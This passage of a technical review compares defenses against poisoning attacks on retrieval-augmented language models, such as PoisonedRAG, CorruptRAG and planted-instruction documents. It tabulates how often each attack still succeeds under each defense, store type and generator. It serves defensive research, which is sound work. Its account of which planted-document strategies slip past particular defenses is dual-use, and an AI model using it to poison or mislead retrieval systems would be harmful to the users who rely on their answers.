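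| Zhao and colleagues | 1 | Llama 3.1 8B | A model judges that the answer endorses the false claim | 34% |

A defense can lower the attack success rate much less when that rate starts at 34% than when it starts at 97%. The two tests on Llama 3.1 8B both used one planted document and five retrieved passages, but their results differ by 22 points, probably in part because they were scored differently.

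The papers also use the same names for different things. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, "paraphrasing" means rewriting the retrieved passages, but in *DenialRAG* it means rewriting the user's question. Yu and colleagues define "clean utility" as the share of clean questions that the system answers, correctly or not.

### Four runs of each question

Dahal and Xiong isolate the effect of a defense by running each question four times, with clean and with poisoned search results, both with and without the defense. The attacker's answer, the generator and its settings stay the same across the four runs.

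Call an answer bad if it gives the attacker's answer. On the poisoned results, a defense prevents an attack when it removes a bad answer, and introduces one when a bad answer appears that wasn't there before. A defense might introduce a bad answer by, for example, discarding the genuine passage that had outweighed the false one. The benefit is the difference:

**net reduction = attacks prevented − attacks introduced**

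Dahal and Xiong tested adapted versions of TrustRAG and RobustRAG, along with a simple prompt that warned the model about unreliable evidence. The table shows their results for 100 HotpotQA questions, each with one planted passage. Llama 3 8B generated the answers, and the last two columns show the results of scoring those same answers with a second method.

| Defense | Prevented | Introduced | Bad answers, by string matching | Endorsed the false answer, by judge | Judge uncertain |
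|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 60 | 35 | 9 |
| RobustRAG | 15 | 15 | 60 | 34 | 13 |
| Warning prompt | 7 | 19 | 72 | 61 | 10 |
| TrustRAG | 20 | 20 | 60 | 11 | 10 |

TrustRAG prevented 20 of 60 attacks, but it also introduced new ones, and its net reduction by string matching was zero. Counting only prevented attacks would therefore overstate its benefit. With five planted passages per question, it prevented 65 attacks and introduced one.

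The clean runs matter because a defense can add bad answers even when nobody has attacked. TrustRAG raised the number of clean answers containing the false answer from 17 to 29, while the number under poisoning was 60 with or without it. This makes it misleading to measure the effect of poisoning by subtracting the clean count from the poisoned count, as is common. That difference fell from 43 (60 − 17) to 31 (60 − 29) with TrustRAG, but only because the results on clean questions got worse.

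### Mentioning a false answer and endorsing it

String matching counts an answer as bad even if it mentions the false claim only to reject it. This matters most for defenses that make the model discuss its evidence. On a separate set of clean questions, TrustRAG's answers had a median length of about 170 words, easily long enough to mention a claim and reject it.

Dahal and Xiong therefore had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each answer endorsed the false claim. By this measure, TrustRAG looked like the best of the three defenses, lowering the number of endorsements from 35 to 11. On Natural Questions, RobustRAG did slightly better than TrustRAG by string matching, with 42 bad answers against 46, but TrustRAG did better by endorsement, with 7 against 20.

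The researchers also read all 40 pairs of HotpotQA answers in which string matching indicated that TrustRAG had prevented or introduced the false answer. They confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions but only 6 of the 20 introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the model mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it. The confirmed cases give a net reduction of 10, smaller than the judge's 24, but the two figures cover different answers. Another 40 responses contained the false answer both with and without TrustRAG, and some of those may have changed from endorsing it to rejecting it.

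The judge was often unsure, but not often enough to change the HotpotQA result. If every uncertain TrustRAG answer were an endorsement and no uncertain undefended answer were, TrustRAG would still have the lower figure, 21 against 35. The warning prompt's harmful effect also holds under the least favorable assumption about uncertain answers, at 61 against 44. When the judge gave a definite label, it agreed with human readers on 64 of 69 answers, in a sample chosen to include many difficult ones.

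TrustRAG's effect on accuracy for ordinary users is still unknown. On 200 clean HotpotQA questions, the judge marked 29 of its answers correct and couldn't classify 147, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from 14.5% to 88%. The unclassified answers may be good but long-winded, or they may not answer the question.

### One-document attacks under defense

Zhao and colleagues used endorsement scoring to test five one-document attacks against four defenses. The table shows attack success on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B. InstructRAG asks the model to reason about which passages to trust before answering. The last column, "separate answers", shows a defense in the style of RobustRAG.

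| Attack | No defense | InstructRAG | Paraphrasing | AstuteRAG | Separate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, one text | 34% | 31% | 37% | 15% | 25% |
| Direct command | 49% | 46% | 45% | 29% | 33% |
| AuthChain | 58% | 59% | 60% | 13% | 41% |
| CorruptRAG | 65% | 57% | 58% | 35% | 48% |
| MONOLOGUE | 82% | 71% | 63% | 30% | 43% |

AstuteRAG, which compares the retrieved passages with the model's memory, was the most effective defense against every attack. It worked much better against AuthChain, which appeals to authority, than against CorruptRAG, which presents its claim as an update and still succeeded more than half as often as it did with no defense. A claimed update implies that the model's memory is out of date, so checking passages against that memory may help less.

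Results also varied by dataset. Against AstuteRAG, MONOLOGUE still succeeded 46% of the time on HotpotQA but only 21% on MS MARCO. The researchers reused the same documents against every defense, so an attacker who knew which defense was in place might do better.

The choice of generator can matter more than the choice of defense. *DenialRAG* tested six models, and the table shows how often CorruptRAG succeeded against each on Natural Questions, as measured by string matching.

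| Generator | No defense | InstructRAG | TrustRAG | RobustRAG | AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77% | 74% | 70% | 16% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 60% | 53% | 18% | 34% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 41% | 66% | 13% | 20% |
| GPT-5-mini | 83% | 24% | 62% | 15% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82% | 20% | 72% | 20% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 60% | 16% | 40% | 6% | 54% |

AstuteRAG almost eliminated the attack on GPT-5.2 but did little on GPT-5-mini or DeepSeek-V4-flash. InstructRAG barely helped the two small open models but worked well on the newer ones. This may be why Dahal and Xiong's warning prompt backfired, since they tried it on a small open model too. Operators can't assume a defense will keep working after they change models.

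TrustRAG's poor results here may be largely due to scoring by string matching. For a single PoisonedRAG text on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B, *DenialRAG* reports a 47% attack success rate against TrustRAG, while TrustRAG's own paper reports 9%. Dahal and Xiong's two scores on a similar model, 46 by string matching and 7 by endorsement, are close to those figures.

The difference between the two papers' results for RobustRAG is harder to explain. On Llama 3.1 8B, they report nearly the same success rates for CorruptRAG against no defense (66% and 65%), InstructRAG (60% and 57%) and AstuteRAG (34% and 35%). But against RobustRAG, *DenialRAG* reports 18% and Zhao and colleagues report 48%. Stricter scoring can't explain this gap, because the stricter method produced the higher figure. The two teams probably combined RobustRAG's separate answers differently.

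Small software errors can also produce gaps this large. An early version of Dahal and Xiong's program saved only the first line of RobustRAG's answers, so the defense appeared to cut bad answers on HotpotQA from 60 to 23. With the full answers restored, the count was 60.

### When the attacker plants five documents

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark covers 13 attacks and 7 defenses. Its retrieval scores imply that the attacker planted about five texts per question, and those texts filled most of the top five results. The table shows results on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini. Without an attack, the system answered 82% of these questions correctly.

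| Defense | PoisonedRAG success | Correct answers | CorruptRAG success | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 27% | 88% | 4% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 27% | 89% | 4% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 39% | 62% | 37% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 39% | 69% | 23% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 43% | 26% | 46% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 68% | 4% | 70% |

TrustRAG was clearly the best defense, partly because five similar texts form the kind of cluster it is designed to detect. AstuteRAG did far worse than it had against single documents. With the same generator and dataset, it held CorruptRAG to 20% success in *DenialRAG*'s one-document test, but only to 69% here. The model's internal knowledge seems to help much less against five false passages than against one.

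Adding correct documents to the store also helped. With five extra correct texts per question, CorruptRAG's success fell from 88% to 50%, and with thirty it fell to 20%. PoisonedRAG succeeded 11% of the time with five extra texts and 3% with thirty. The extra texts pushed many of the false ones out of the top five. This defense requires no extra model calls when a question is asked, but the operator has to know which questions an attacker will target and what the correct answers are. The researchers also put the question at the start of each correct text, and ordinary documents rarely begin that way.

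Kumar and Sahaym compared filters without a generator, so their results show what each filter removes. For each question, they planted five PoisonedRAG passages and gave every filter the same ten search results. RAGDefender, a filter not in the earlier tests, looks for groups of similar passages. The contradiction check comes from ReliabilityRAG.

| Filter | Poison missed | Genuine passages removed | Time per question |
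|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% | 0.5% | 0.50 seconds |
| RAGuard | 19% | 6.5% | 0.49 seconds |
| TrustRAG, clustering only | 0% | 15% | 0.13 seconds |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 2.5% | 0.02 seconds |
| Contradiction check | 93.5% | 46% | 7.3 seconds |

The removal and miss rates are for Natural Questions, and the times are averages over four collections on an ordinary desktop processor. The contradiction check kept nearly all the poisoned passages and removed almost half the genuine ones. Five planted passages that agree with one another can easily be the largest consistent group. On financial documents, TrustRAG's clustering removed two-thirds of the genuine passages.

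### Combining defenses

Since defenses fail in different ways, combining several should stop more attacks than using any one. Qian tested this with three layers of defense against one fluent poisoned document per question. The first layer combined keyword and embedding search. The second was a reranker, a model that reads the question and each passage together and reorders the results. The third answered from each passage separately and took a vote among the answers.

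| Defense | Attack success | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | – |
| Reranker | 46.8% | 0.12 seconds |
| Combined search and reranker | 41.5% | 0.12 seconds |
| Vote among 5 passages | 38.2% | 5 times the response time |
| All three, 5 passages | 25.6% | 6 times |
| All three, 10 passages | 21.3% | 11 times |

Better search and the vote seem to work almost independently. Better search left 72% of the attack's original 57.5% success rate, and the vote left 66% of it. If the two effects were independent, together they would leave a success rate of 57.5% × 0.72 × 0.66, or about 27%, which is close to the 25.6% that Qian measured. Going from five passages to ten nearly doubles the response time again and gains only four more points.

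Even the most resource-intensive combination of defenses let through more than a fifth of the attacks, although these were not designed to evade it. When Qian optimized the documents against the reranker, their success rate against combined search and reranking rose from 41.5% to 44.1%. Qian did not test the adapted attack against the vote.

A combination of defenses can also look better than it is if one of them refuses to answer too often, as happened with He's three defenses on the building regulations.

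Single defenses that call the model again add less overhead than Qian's combinations, but the overhead is still noticeable. In Wei and colleagues' timings, AstuteRAG took 1.6 times as long as ordinary RAG, InstructRAG and TrustRAG about twice as long, RobustRAG 3.4 times and ShieldRAG nearly five times. Solanki and colleagues consider the overhead of TrustRAG and RobustRAG too high for their real-time military system. Checks that don't call the model can take very little time. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that its defense takes about 5 to 35 milliseconds, in a system that takes 1.9 seconds to respond.

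### The three families in three kinds of store

These head-to-head tests provide little evidence about provenance as a defense. Kumar and Sahaym included a score for each source, but the source's identity perfectly separated poisoned documents from clean ones in their data, so they don't count the result as evidence of detection. In the intrusion-detection system, giving less weight to less trusted sources did not change the results under poisoning when it was the only defense.

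The final table therefore draws on separate experiments, so its percentages can't be used to rank the families. In the table, official publications and company financial reports count as closed stores because vetted staff write them, while Wikipedia and Google results count as open. None of the experiments covered here used a semi-open store such as a company wiki or ticket system, so the failures listed for those stores are predictions.

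| Defense and store | What it needs | Best evidence | How it fails | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance, closed | A list of approved files | He: attack success fell from 15.7% to 2.3%, with five planted passages per question | Insiders with approval rights; poison merged into a graph before the check | Staff time; real updates wait for approval |
| Provenance, semi-open | The original writer's identity on every chunk | **No direct test** | Stolen accounts; customer text labeled as staff text | Not measured |
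| Provenance, open | A search ranking that is hard to manipulate | ReliabilityRAG: a planted instruction succeeded 22% of the time from first place and 1% from last | A false page that ranks first | Median response time rose from 0.25 to 1.32 seconds |
| Consensus, closed | A second source for each fact | RAGShield: caught all 430 altered figures in tax publications | Facts stated only once; figures in unusual formats | False alarms on real updates not measured |
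| Consensus, semi-open | Several people who know the subject independently | **No direct test** | Colleagues who repeat one another's mistakes | Not measured |
| Consensus, open | More correct passages than false ones | RobustRAG: success fell from 37–97% to 3–15%, with one corrupt passage in ten | Groups of false pages; subjects with little coverage | 1.2 to 3.7 times the response time |
| Anomaly detection, closed | A visible trace, such as several similar passages | Kumar and Sahaym: RAGDefender caught 92% of poison in financial documents, with five planted passages per question | Missed 34% in legal contracts; a lone document forms no group | Removed 12% of genuine financial passages |
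| Anomaly detection, semi-open | Clean examples from every kind of contributor | **No direct test** | Honest messages that look odd | Not measured |
| Anomaly detection, open | Clean questions for setting the threshold | Dahal and Xiong: score gaps stopped 59 of 60 one-passage attacks on HotpotQA and 32 of 64 on Natural Questions | Stopped 0 of 96 five-passage attacks on HotpotQA | Blocks about 1% of clean questions |
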